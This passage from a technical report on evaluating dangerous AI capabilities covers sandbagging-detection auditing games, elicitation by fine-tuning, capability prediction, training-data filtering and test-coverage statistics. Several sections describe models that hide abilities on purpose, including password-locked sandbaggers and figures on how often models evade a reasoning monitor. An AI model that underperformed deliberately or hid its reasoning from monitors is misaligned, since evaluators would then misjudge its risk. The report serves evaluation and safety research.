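Without training, they classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrongly concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The scoring rule probably led them to exaggerate their confidence, but it doesn't explain their mistake about Cedar.

The auditors' most instructive mistake involved Yew, a copy of a small model they already had as a trusted comparison, altered only to appear larger. They expected a larger model to do better, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious. Prompting also misled them, because seemingly unrelated prompts raised honest models' scores at least as much as the sandbaggers'. Their deception probes correctly and fairly consistently flagged Cedar, but harmless quirks in other models also triggered the probes, and the auditors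 did not trust the probes enough to act on the warning.

With training, the auditors classified two of the five models correctly. Their main technique was to fine-tune a model on one correct demonstration of a task and see how much its score on that task rose. Cedar's scores rose strongly, so they caught it, and they also cleared Maple. But they ran out of time to train any model on the hacking tasks. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking, so they lowered their estimate for Oak and misclassified it. After the game, the researchers found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

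One correct demonstration of the right task restored every hidden ability in the game. It also raised the scores of some honest models. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, enough to keep the auditors suspicious.

This kind of training recovered the abilities of both models it was tested on, but with so few cases the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 78%. Researchers would need to recover the abilities of 29 models without a miss to bring that limit below 10%. The two models also came from the same base model, so they are not fully independent. Taylor and colleagues accept that they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models and a single team of auditors.

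The practical advice from these experiments is to focus less on detecting sandbagging. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it on the task and measure the result, without deciding whether it was hiding anything. This is sensible, but the training may have taught the model something it could not do before, so the developer then has to ask whether the ability was already there.

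### Does training reveal an ability or create it?

Whether training revealed a dangerous ability or created it matters more when attackers can't train the model themselves. If the model's weights are public, an attacker can repeat the training, so the ability is a danger either way. If users can only send prompts, an ability that training created is no immediate threat, but one that training revealed might come out under a prompt that nobody has tried. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

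*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as training that makes already accessible behaviour more reliable, and creation as training that expands what the model can access. The paper rejects the view that imitating examples only elicits abilities while reinforcement learning creates them, and argues that a higher score after either kind of training does not show which occurred. Accessibility, like presence in the occupancy model, needs a cut-off for how rare a behaviour can be and still count. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal framework for separating teaching from elicitation, but researchers have mostly had to rely on rougher comparisons.

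Researchers can give the same training to a model that lacks the ability. If its score rises as much, the training probably taught the skill. The auditing game came close to this with its trusted comparison model, which gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles after one demonstration. A gain of that size is weak evidence that a model was hiding something. But the comparison model was known only to be honest, and it could have had some ability at the puzzles that ordinary prompts did not bring out. A model trained without any of the relevant material would be a better control, but it is expensive to make.

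As a kind of control, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on the weak answers those models already gave without the password. This raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, though much less than fine-tuning on good demonstrations did. Weak answers could hardly have taught the models to outperform those answers, so the models probably had the extra capability already.

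The amount of training a model needs to learn a task is also informative, because it should need less if it has already partly learned the task. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which a language model learned to match medical terms to their catalogue numbers. The model learned pairs more accurately if it had partly learned them beforehand, and the pairs it had learned best beforehand settled first, after about four to eight passes through the data.

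However, the speed of learning does not settle whether a model was hiding an ability. In the auditing game, one demonstration took most models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. Slow learning can also mislead. Greenblatt and colleagues compared small models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training with models that had learned to hide it afterwards. The first group needed two to four times as much data to recover the ability, although both groups had it.

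A third check is whether the improvement carries over to tasks that were not part of the training. Copying a sequence of moves should not help with other tasks, and when the researchers trained Cedar on tic-tac-toe, its other scores did not improve much. But one demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. An answer about science is unlikely to teach a model to play tic-tac-toe, so the demonstration seems to have brought out an ability Cedar already had. Greenblatt and colleagues found similar transfer, even between subjects locked with different passwords.

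A lack of transfer between tasks is weak evidence that a model has no hidden capability. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking at all, although it already had the ability to hack. Some transfer is also normal in models without hidden capabilities, since a programming demonstration helped the comparison model with reasoning puzzles as much as a demonstration of the puzzles did.

The password gives ground truth for the ability the researchers planted, but not for everything the model can do. It raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, while a single demonstration raised the score by 35. The extra 22 points may be new learning, or an ability that the password failed to bring out.

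On this evidence, the strongest sign that training revealed an ability is a large gain that comes from very little training, spreads to unrelated tasks, and does not appear in comparable models. Cedar comes close to this pattern. A gain of 10 points on the trained task alone could mean that training revealed the ability or that training taught it.

### Can behaviour show that an ability is absent?

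An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read replies cannot use any of these training methods. Mahran (October 2026) argued in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that such an auditor can show from behaviour that a model draws a distinction, but that no amount of testing can show the model is unable to draw one unless the model cooperates. A safety argument that infers the absence of an ability from behaviour alone must therefore assume cooperation.

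The theory has three main premises:

- Every agent, including the evaluator, sorts its inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. Mahran calls this sorting a partition.
- An agent's reply depends only on which group the input falls into. It carries no memory from one prompt to the next, and the random seed used in sampling counts as part of the input.
- An evaluator can grade correctly only if the acceptable replies depend on distinctions that it can draw itself.

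A model can hide its ability to detect a difference between inputs by ignoring that difference in its replies. Suppose an evaluator shows two models worked solutions to arithmetic problems but checks only the final digit, both in the solution and in the reply. One model can detect whether the reasoning is valid, and the other reads only the final digit. If both reply with the right digit, the evaluator can't tell them apart, so the first model can appear to have only the second model's ability. But a model can't act on a difference that it doesn't detect. For example, a model that reads every 8 as a 3 must give the same reply to two solutions that differ only in whether they end in 8 or 3, so the evaluator can catch the error by trying both.

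If a model draws every distinction that a weaker agent draws, it can work out how the weaker agent would group any input and apply that agent's rule for replying to that group. If it does this for every input, its replies will be the same as the weaker agent's, and an evaluator who sees only replies cannot distinguish the two, however long the test or skilled the evaluator.

That last step is nearly true by definition, since two models that always behave identically will pass and fail the same tests. The more substantial claim is that a stronger model can always imitate a weaker one. The proof shows only that a suitable rule exists, not that the model can find or compute it. The model would also have to know how a weaker agent would answer. Mahran describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models tried to sandbag under a monitor that read their reasoning. Among the successful attempts,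 16–36% got past the monitor when the models knew about it, compared with 2–6% when they did not, so most attempts still left visible signs even when the models knew they were being monitored.

Telling inputs apart is also different from doing a task, since a model can distinguish two difficult mathematics problems and be unable to solve either. Mahran accepts this and notes that any system able to copy its prompt can distinguish every input from every other. Language models can generally do that, so when they fail a test, it is usually not because they couldn't distinguish two inputs. The part of the theory about catching models that can't distinguish inputs is therefore of little use for determining what language models can do.

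Mahran's argument doesn't cover training, because fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces what Mahran counts as a different agent. Fine-tuning can therefore expose capabilities that no test of the unchanged model would. Adding random noise to the weights also changes the agent, and it might disrupt the hiding before it damages the capability. Mahran cites work by Tice and colleagues in which models were instructed to underperform, and noise raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Taylor and colleagues got much weaker results in their game. The best score under noise was on average 9% above the normal score on tasks where the models were hiding something, but it was also 4% above on tasks where they weren't.

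Mahran predicts that if prompting fails to reveal a hidden capability, prompting the model harder will not make the concealment easier to detect, but a sharper evaluator may. Nobody has tested this yet.

The theory also leaves open how likely concealment is, and that is what a tester needs in order to use a negative result. Let c be the probability that a model with the ability hides it throughout the test. If an unconcealed ability shows on each attempt with probability p, then:

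P(n failures | present) = c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n

Assuming cooperation means setting c to zero. The earlier example did this, and with p at 0.1, 42 failures lowered the probability of presence from 80% to 5%. If c is 5%, the same 42 failures lower it only to 20%, and no number of further failures can take it below 17%. To go lower, a tester has to reduce c, for instance by training the model on the task. Mahran is therefore right that behaviour alone cannot prove absence, but it can still make absence much more likely if there are good reasons to think that c is small.

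### From planted abilities to natural ones

Miss rates vary a lot even among planted cases. Before the main auditing game, Taylor and colleagues held a trial with simpler models and 40 person-hours. The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms about the three honest models. In the main game, they had four times as long before training began but did much worse. A miss rate measured for one way of hiding an ability is therefore weak evidence about the rate for another, and natural cases may differ from both.

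Planted cases are probably too easy a test of elicitation by training. Greenblatt and colleagues explain that their locked models follow a simple rule and have had recent practice at the hidden task, so the ability may be easy to recover. A natural ability may depend on its context in more complicated ways, or appear too rarely for reinforcement learning to find it. It may also go unseen without any concealment, like the factual answers that Gekhman and colleagues detected in hidden states. A model that hides an ability for its own reasons might adapt to the training, unlike a password-locked model.

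The game may, however, understate how well methods that rely on reading a model's writing would work. Researchers trained the game's sandbaggers directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in their transcripts. A model that has to decide for itself when and how to underperform may do some of that reasoning in writing, where a monitor could find it.

Other differences make it uncertain whether these results apply to dangerous capabilities in today's best models. Both studies used far weaker open models, on tasks with clear right answers. Dangerous work is often more open-ended, with no correct demonstration to train on.

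Suppose a test misses 10% of planted abilities and gives no false alarms. If a model had a 30% chance of having the ability before the test, a negative result lowers this to 4%. But if the test misses half of natural abilities, the correct figure is 18%. No experiment shows which miss rate applies to a natural case, so a developer should report both probabilities.

The results are more useful for rejecting tests than for approving them. A method that misses abilities its designers know are there, as prompting did with Cedar, gives little reassurance about an ability nobody has seen. If a method finds every planted ability, that shows only that it can work. Developers could learn more by hiding abilities in several different ways in copies of the model they intend to release, and judging the test by its highest miss rate.

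## Predicting where a capability will appear from task demands and measured abilities

Training a model on a dangerous task can bring out an ability that prompting missed, but nobody can do this for every task that might matter. Testers can also try to predict how a model would do on a task it has never attempted. They rate how much the task demands of several abilities, measure the model's level of each, and compare the two. The prediction could supply a value for the presence probability ψ, which the occupancy model can't estimate from failures alone.

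Suppose only specialist knowledge and planning matter, and an expert rates each task from 0 to 5 on both. A model has tried four tasks, and a tester wants to know about a fifth:

| Task | Knowledge needed | Planning needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | solved |
| B | 1 | 3 | solved |
| C | 4 | 4 | failed |
| D | 1 | 4 | failed |
| E | 4 | 3 | not tried |

The model failed C, the task most similar to E. But it solved A, so it seems to have enough knowledge for E, and it solved B, so it can probably plan well enough too. It also failed D, which needs hardly any knowledge, so poor planning is a likely explanation for both failures. E needs less planning than C, so the tester should expect the model to solve it.

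This prediction assumes that the ratings are right, that the recorded results weren't flukes, and that using knowledge and planning together is no harder than using each separately. A model that can do both might still fail when it has to combine them. If E is easy to test, testing it is better than predicting the result.

### Working backwards from results to abilities

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turned this reasoning into a statistical method called measurement layouts. A researcher draws a diagram of how a task's features and a system's abilities combine to produce success or failure, and writes an equation for each link. Bayesian inference then estimates the abilities that best explain the recorded results, with a margin of error for each. The researcher can put these estimates into the same equations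 to predict the chance of success on a new task.

They first applied it to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents search for a reward in a simulated 3D arena. For each of 69 tasks, the inputs were the reward's size, its distance, and its position relative to the agent. Leaving out some adjustments for noise and for agents that favour one side, the equation was:

P(success) = logistic(navigation ability − navigation demand) × logistic(visual ability − visual demand)

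The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The two probabilities are multiplied because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from moving well.

Burden and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the tasks, fitted the layout to the rest, and repeated this 15 times. For agents that succeeded on between 20% and 70% of tasks, the layout predicted results on the tasks set aside better than the agent's average success rate did. Outside that range, an agent nearly always gets the same result, so the average already predicts well.

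A second experiment is more relevant to hidden capabilities. One team simulated 30 agents with known abilities, and another team tried to infer those abilities from test results alone. The tests covered object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Some agents had object permanence but failed because of a weakness elsewhere. A tester looking only at their scores could have recorded a false negative, but the second team was very good at finding the real cause. Across all the agents, it described their abilities correctly about 75% of the time.

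The second team failed to identify the "fraudsters", agents that seemed to have object permanence but followed simpler strategies, such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. Another agent had object permanence only in tasks that involved cups. The layout did not include the type of task, so the team wrongly took the agent's failures on tasks without cups as evidence that it lacked the ability. The same mistake can happen when a layout leaves out any other condition that an ability depends on. For the 13 agents built only from features in the layout, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for all 30 agents.

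### Can a strong ability make up for a weak one?

Multiplying probabilities means that one weak ability can ruin an agent's chances. On other tasks, strength in one ability may compensate for weakness in another. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, used a formula that allows for both possibilities. They call the gap between an ability and the demand for it a margin, and combine the margins like this:

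score = α − (1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

The logistic function turns the score into a probability of success. The intercept, α, is the same for every task. As τ approaches zero, the second part of the formula becomes the ordinary average of the margins, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. When τ is very large, only the smallest margin counts.

The same abilities can lead to quite different conclusions about a task, depending on how far one ability can compensate for another. Suppose the model in the opening example has a knowledge ability of 4.5 and a planning ability of 3.5, and α is zero. On task D, its margins are +3.5 and −0.5. Its chance of success is 82% if the abilities compensate fully, 54% if τ is 1, and 38% if only the weakest ability counts.

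Prunty and colleagues chose a τ of 1 because it worked best for recovering the abilities of simulated agents. They did not show that real models combine their abilities this way. For a dangerous task, it seems sensible to report the prediction under more than one rule for combining abilities, since assuming that strong abilities can't make up for a weak one would make the model look safer.

### Predictions for unfamiliar tasks

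Burden and colleagues tested their predictions on new tasks from the same test sets, which gives little evidence about how well the method works on other kinds of tasks. Their method also needs someone who knows the subject well enough to draw the diagram. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed scales that apply to any text-based task and tested them on whole benchmarks left out of the fitting.

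The 18 scales run from 0 to "5 or above". They cover abilities such as logical reasoning, kinds of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people (average correlation 0.86).

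Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They trained a separate forest for each of 15 language models, with the 19 ratings as inputs and that model's results as the data. For comparison, they trained one predictor on a numerical summary of the question's words and made another by fine-tuning a language model on the full text.

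The table gives the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| These questions, but others from the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
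| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The bottom row most closely resembles predicting a dangerous capability from harmless tests. Demand ratings still work there, but they put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The word-based predictor did no better than guessing, so a question's resemblance to earlier ones can be a very poor guide, as task C was for task E.

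The decline was larger for models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the overall decline to gaps in the data, since the benchmarks make different demands and leaving one out removes some of them, and to having too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. Models have since improved a lot, so the same questions would presumably reveal even less about the limits of current models.

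The predicted success rates were still fairly accurate on average, typically differing from the real rates by about four percentage points even on unfamiliar benchmarks. A predictor can get the overall rate right without knowing which questions the model will solve. Such a predictor may be good enough for estimating how many of 1,000 tasks a model could do, but a developer worried about one particular attack needs to know whether the model could carry it out.

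Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, provided no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It may still answer some questions above that level, and an attacker who can check the answers may be satisfied with a success rate of 5%. To estimate success at higher levels, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results plus an artificial point that sets success to zero at level 20. That point has half the total weight in the fit, so far beyond the hardest questions the curve depends more on this assumption than on the model's results.

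### Choosing the next test

Predictions can also help testers decide what to test next. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) did this with a map that places similar capabilities close together. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 78 mathematical capabilities, such as Taylor series and Markov chains, and wrote about 109 problems for each. A text encoder converted each capability's description into coordinates, which the researchers reduced to two dimensions.

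They then used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby points have similar scores. It gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every capability on the map. In the simplest case, with a single test and no random error in the score, the equations are:

prediction = average + ρ × (tested score − average)

remaining uncertainty = √(1 − ρ²) × initial uncertainty

The correlation between the tested and untested capabilities, ρ, falls as the distance between them grows. Suppose the average score is 50% and the model scores 90% on the tested capability. For a close neighbour with a ρ of 0.8, the predicted score is 82%, and the uncertainty falls by 40%. For a distant capability with a ρ of 0.2, the predicted score is 58%, and the uncertainty falls by only 2%.

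Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for picking the next test. One picks the capability with the largest uncertainty, and the other picks the test that should most reduce total uncertainty across the untested capabilities. They fitted the map to OpenAI's o3-mini using up to half of the capabilities and predicted its scores on the other half. The two rules reduced prediction error at a similar pace, but the second reduced uncertainty faster. This makes sense, because the most uncertain capability may be an isolated one, and testing it would then reveal little about the others.

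To find what a model does well, which neither rule specifically targets, Afkanpour and colleagues suggest the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted score. Suppose one dangerous capability has a predicted score of 20% with a standard error of 5 points, and another has a predicted score of 10% with a standard error of 20 points. Adding two standard errors gives 30% and 50%, so the tester would try the second capability first despite its lower predicted score.

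The method has had little testing on tasks unlike those it learned from, because the held-out capabilities came from the same list of mathematical topics. Its assumption of smoothness could also fail for dangerous capabilities. Two tasks with almost identical descriptions could differ greatly in difficulty if one needs a tool that the model doesn't have. The tester could add tools and budgets as dimensions of the map, but would then need more tests to fill it.

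### What the results of one model leave open

When testers fit the formula from Prunty and colleagues to a single model, they can raise every ability by one point and lower α by one point without changing any prediction. The results can therefore show that the model is better at language than at planning, but they can't show how high either ability is.

Prunty and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating 20 agents with known abilities. When they estimated a separate α for each agent, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for the agents' relative strengths but only 0.12 for their overall level. When all the agents shared one α, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98. The researchers also used the estimates to judge which of two agents was better suited to a piece of work, and were right 53% of the time with separate values of α and 90% of the time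 with a shared one.

A tester who only wants to predict whether the same model will solve a new task doesn't need to resolve this, because the predictions are the same either way. It matters when comparing the model with other models or with a fixed threshold. For example, a developer might know that an earlier model with a planning ability of 4 could carry out a certain attack, and want to know whether the new model has reached that level. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by defining each ability as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, but that counts any general handicap as a lack of ability.

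Sharing α has a similar drawback, because it assumes that all models lose the same amount for reasons unrelated to the task's demands. A model that often refuses would therefore seem weaker in every ability. The simulation could not reveal such errors, because Prunty and colleagues generated the agents' results with the same formula they used to analyse them. They left to future work a fuller joint model that would estimate how much each demand matters. Nobody can tell from one model's results whether it succeeds at planning tasks because it plans well or because planning matters less than the formula assumes.

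*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) fits far more models together, using the results of more than 4,400 models on over 21,500 questions. Its method describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers, and predicts success from how well the two lists match. For a new model, it starts with an estimate based on the earlier models and improves it with each answer. Wu and colleagues used these predictions to choose questions, and estimated a model's accuracy as precisely as random selection would with up to five times as many questions.

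They also correct for errors in the predictions, so the margin of error is valid in large samples even if the predictions are poor. But this guarantee covers only a model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions, not its result on a single question it hasn't tried. Past results are least informative about the hardest questions. If every earlier model failed a question, the results show that it is difficult, but not which abilities would be enough to solve it. Demand ratings don't have this limitation, because they come from the question itself.

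### Missing training data as evidence of absence

A model can't recall facts it never learned, so its training data is also evidence about what it can do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed documents about areas of biology that could be relevant to weapons. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, between 8% and 9% of the documents.

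The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions about related but harmless knowledge. The format mattered because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test. In the most demanding version, the options never appeared together, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, and their other abilities did not noticeably decline.

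A low score could also mean that a model has the knowledge but doesn't show it. O'Brien and colleagues could check this because they also tested circuit breaking, which disrupts how a fully trained model processes harmful text. Circuit breaking also produced low scores, but it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models still scored low after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology.

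This is much better evidence of absence than a failed test alone, because we know a reason why the models should lack the knowledge, and the kind of training that restored suppressed knowledge in other models did not restore it in these.

However, this evidence is only about what the models had learned. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Because the capability appeared only when the abstract was supplied, a test without documents would provide little evidence about a model that can search the web. They add that someone with a search tool could look up the information directly, which may limit how much extra help the model provides.

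A tester could include the training data in an estimate of ψ like this:

ψ = P(knows) × P(capable if it knows) + P(doesn't know) × P(capable if it doesn't know)

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being capable with the knowledge and a 2% chance without it. If filtering leaves a 5% chance that the model has the knowledge, ψ is about 5%. If users can paste the knowledge into the prompt, and this works as well as having learned it, ψ rises to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two conditions need separate values of ψ.

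The experiment has other limits. The questions test factual knowledge, and a real weapons project would also require practical skills. The models were small, and even the unfiltered one was trained only until it got about half of the original questions right. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology.

O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Without those details, outsiders will find it hard to judge how much a claim of filtering should lower ψ.

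### A correlate may not be a cause

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge scores depend mostly on its size. Size or general ability would therefore probably predict whether an ordinary model has hazardous biological knowledge, but the filtered models had normal general abilities without that knowledge. General ability predicts the knowledge in ordinary models only because the same training data usually supplies both.

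The demand ratings have a similar weakness. They describe what a task seems to require, but an AI model may succeed in another way. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning but AI systems often succeed by matching patterns. If an expert rates a task as needing a lot of planning, the predicted chance of success could be too low, as it was with the milestone method when agents found other routes.

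O'Brien and colleagues could separate cause from correlation by changing only the training data, and later only the prompt. Changing only an ability such as planning is much harder, because any training that improves a model's planning is likely to change other things too.

Even a controlled change can mislead if the test is poor. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make their lack of knowledge last longer. This training often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach a model correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models had got better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. A tester who saw only the higher scores could have concluded that the models had gained dangerous knowledge.

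### When failed tests become training data

All the predictors here learn from recorded results, so they also learn from false negatives. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of task with a command line, but the testers don't provide one and it solves only 20%. A predictor trained on these results will forecast about 20% for new tasks of the same kind. The forecast will look well calibrated against held-out results, because the model didn't have a command line in those tests either, but it will be far too low if someone gives the model one.

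A Gaussian process can make this worse. Its equation for the remaining uncertainty doesn't include the tested score, so a false failure makes the predictions around it just as confident as a true failure would. A tester who always tests where uncertainty is largest will then look elsewhere. More attempts won't correct the false failure if a tool was missing every time, so the tester has to vary the tools and include them among the inputs to the Gaussian process.

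These studies provide little evidence about how well these methods work for dangerous capabilities. Burden and colleagues tested navigation and object permanence, Zhou and colleagues used general benchmarks, Afkanpour and colleagues used mathematics, and Prunty and colleagues focused on office and manual work. O'Brien and colleagues came closest, but they measured a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, and did so directly rather than predicting it from other abilities.

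It seems worth trying to fit a predictor only to harmless tasks, then look for dangerous tasks where the model does much worse than predicted. Suppose a model's results on ordinary programming suggest that it should solve 70% of a set of 50 hacking tasks, but it solves five. That gap is far too large to be bad luck. The model may be refusing or hiding an ability, or hacking may require something that the ratings left out. Such a gap doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything, as the auditors' mistake about Yew showed, but the tester can use it to choose which tasks to try again with better tools or to train the model on.

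## Estimating how much a test suite has covered

Predicting from task demands works only for tasks that somebody has thought of, and a model may do something dangerous that nobody has listed. Testers can still estimate how much they have missed from how often their runs turn up something new. This is one meaning of coverage, but people who test AI models use the word for two other things as well. Suppose a developer tests an agent that handles a company's email and files:

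- Category coverage is the share of listed risks that have at least one test. The developer lists ten risks, such as fraud and privacy breaches, and has a test for each, so category coverage is 100%.
- Condition coverage is the share of possible test conditions that the developer has tried. The agent may or may not have web access, a command line and a large computing budget, which makes eight combinations. The developer has tried two, both without a command line, so condition coverage is 25%.
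- Sample coverage is the probability that the next run will show a kind of behaviour the developer has already seen. After 400 runs, the developer estimates this at 95%.

The developer could truthfully report any of these figures as the coverage of its tests.

### The chance of seeing something new

In those 400 runs, the developer saw 60 kinds of behaviour: 20 of them once, 10 twice and the other 30 more often. The Good–Turing estimate turns these counts into a probability. According to Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of runs, then:

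chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n = 20/400 = 5%

This is because any of the 400 runs could have come last. That run would have shown something new only if no other run showed the same kind, which is true of 20 of the 400. So the chance that the last run shows something the other 399 didn't is about 5%, and the chance that run 401 shows something new should be nearly the same.

The algebra is short. A kind with probability p stays hidden for n runs and then appears on the next with probability p(1 − p)^n. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected probability of something new, which statisticians call the missing mass. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n + 1 runs is the same sum multiplied by n + 1, because the single sighting could fall on any of those runs. Therefore:

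expected missing mass = expected number of kinds seen once in n + 1 runs / (n + 1)

The developer has only n runs, so it uses the count from those. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) shows that this causes an average error of at most about half a percentage point for 400 runs. Chance is a larger source of error. A standard formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points here, so the true figure could easily be 2% or 8%.

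### How many kinds remain

The same counts give a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds, called Chao1 after the statistician Anne Chao. With f₂ as the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

unseen kinds ≥ f₁²/(2f₂) = 20²/(2 × 10) = 20

Suppose all rare kinds are equally likely, and each appears λ times on average in 400 runs. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the number of kinds seen once should be λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once. The number of kinds the developer saw twice was half the number it saw once, so λ is 1, and the number still unseen should equal the number seen once, about 20. If some rare kinds are rarer than others, the same counts imply more unseen kinds, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the formula gives a minimum.

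The true number could be 20 or 20,000. The bound is also uncertain because it depends on small counts. If the developer had seen 15 kinds twice instead of 10, the bound would be 13.

### A catastrophe inside the 5%

The Good–Turing estimate weights behaviour by how often it occurs, regardless of how much harm it does. Suppose the agent deletes the company's backups once in 10,000 runs. A developer who tests it 400 times has a 96% chance of missing this. The deletions contribute only 0.01 percentage points to the 5%, so the estimate would hardly change if the agent never made them. But if customers use the agent a million times, we should expect it to delete backups about 100 times.

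Longer testing lowers the missing mass, but mostly by finding the more common unseen kinds. If the 20 unseen kinds were equally likely, each would have a 0.25% chance of appearing in a given run, and another 400 runs should reveal about 13 of them. The developer would probably still not see the agent delete the backups.

### When to stop testing

Software testers face a similar problem in deciding when to stop a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to try to make it fail. In *STADS*, Böhme treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The probability of discovering a new species then measures the remaining risk.

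*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies this to a fuzzing campaign that has found no errors. An input that exposed an error would also show a new species, so the chance of an error is at most the chance of a new species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new species is therefore also an estimated upper bound on the chance that it exposes an error.

For the email agent, this bound is 5%, which is weaker than the 0.75% that the rule of three gives if none of the 400 runs was harmful. Good–Turing is more useful when testers have already found and fixed some kinds of harmful behaviour and want to estimate how much remains. The rule of three no longer applies directly, because the testers are asking about whichever kinds did not appear in the tests.

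The missing mass also doesn't show how probable any one unseen kind is. To address this, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, calculate an upper limit for the most probable unseen kind. If there are M possible kinds, a simple version of the 95% limit is:

ln(M/0.05)/n

With 100 possible kinds of behaviour and 400 runs, the limit is 1.9%. This is higher than the 0.75% for one behaviour named in advance because it includes the Bonferroni correction for 100 kinds. If nobody knows how many kinds are possible, Colombi and colleagues instead use the average number of kinds that appear per run. Each run of the email agent shows one kind, so their formula gives about 1.8%.

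This leads to a stopping rule in which the tester chooses the smallest probability that matters and keeps testing until the limit falls below it. For the email agent, reaching 0.1% takes about 10,000 runs, and reaching 0.01%, the probability that the agent deletes the backups, takes roughly 120,000.

Colombi and colleagues compared their rule with one used in ecology, which stops when estimated sample coverage passes 99%. They simulated surveys of up to 1,500 species, aiming to find every species with at least a 0.5% chance of appearing in a sample. The coverage rule usually stopped too early when there were few very rare species, and in one case it missed about 10% of the target species. When there were many very rare species, it continued far longer than necessary. The new rule missed almost none of the target species in either case.

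The coverage rule also failed when the records contained errors. If at least 1% of records are mistakes that each look like a new species, estimated coverage can never pass 99%, so the survey never ends. The new rule still stopped at moderate sample sizes in these simulations. An automatic grader that mislabels AI transcripts could cause the same problem for the coverage rule.

Nobody has yet tested this stopping rule on language models. The proof also assumes a number of runs fixed in advance, so it does not strictly apply to a rule that checks the limit repeatedly. If every run shows exactly one kind, the tester can avoid this problem by calculating the required number of runs before starting.

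### Estimating what a language model did not list

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a version of Good–Turing in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* to estimate how much of language models' knowledge hadn't appeared in their answers. They asked nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for a list of 50 human diseases. They checked the answers against outside databases, merged different names for the same thing, and counted how often each item appeared.

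They then estimated how many new items would appear if they asked many more times. If the extra sampling is t times as large as the original, the basic formula is:

new items ≈ t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

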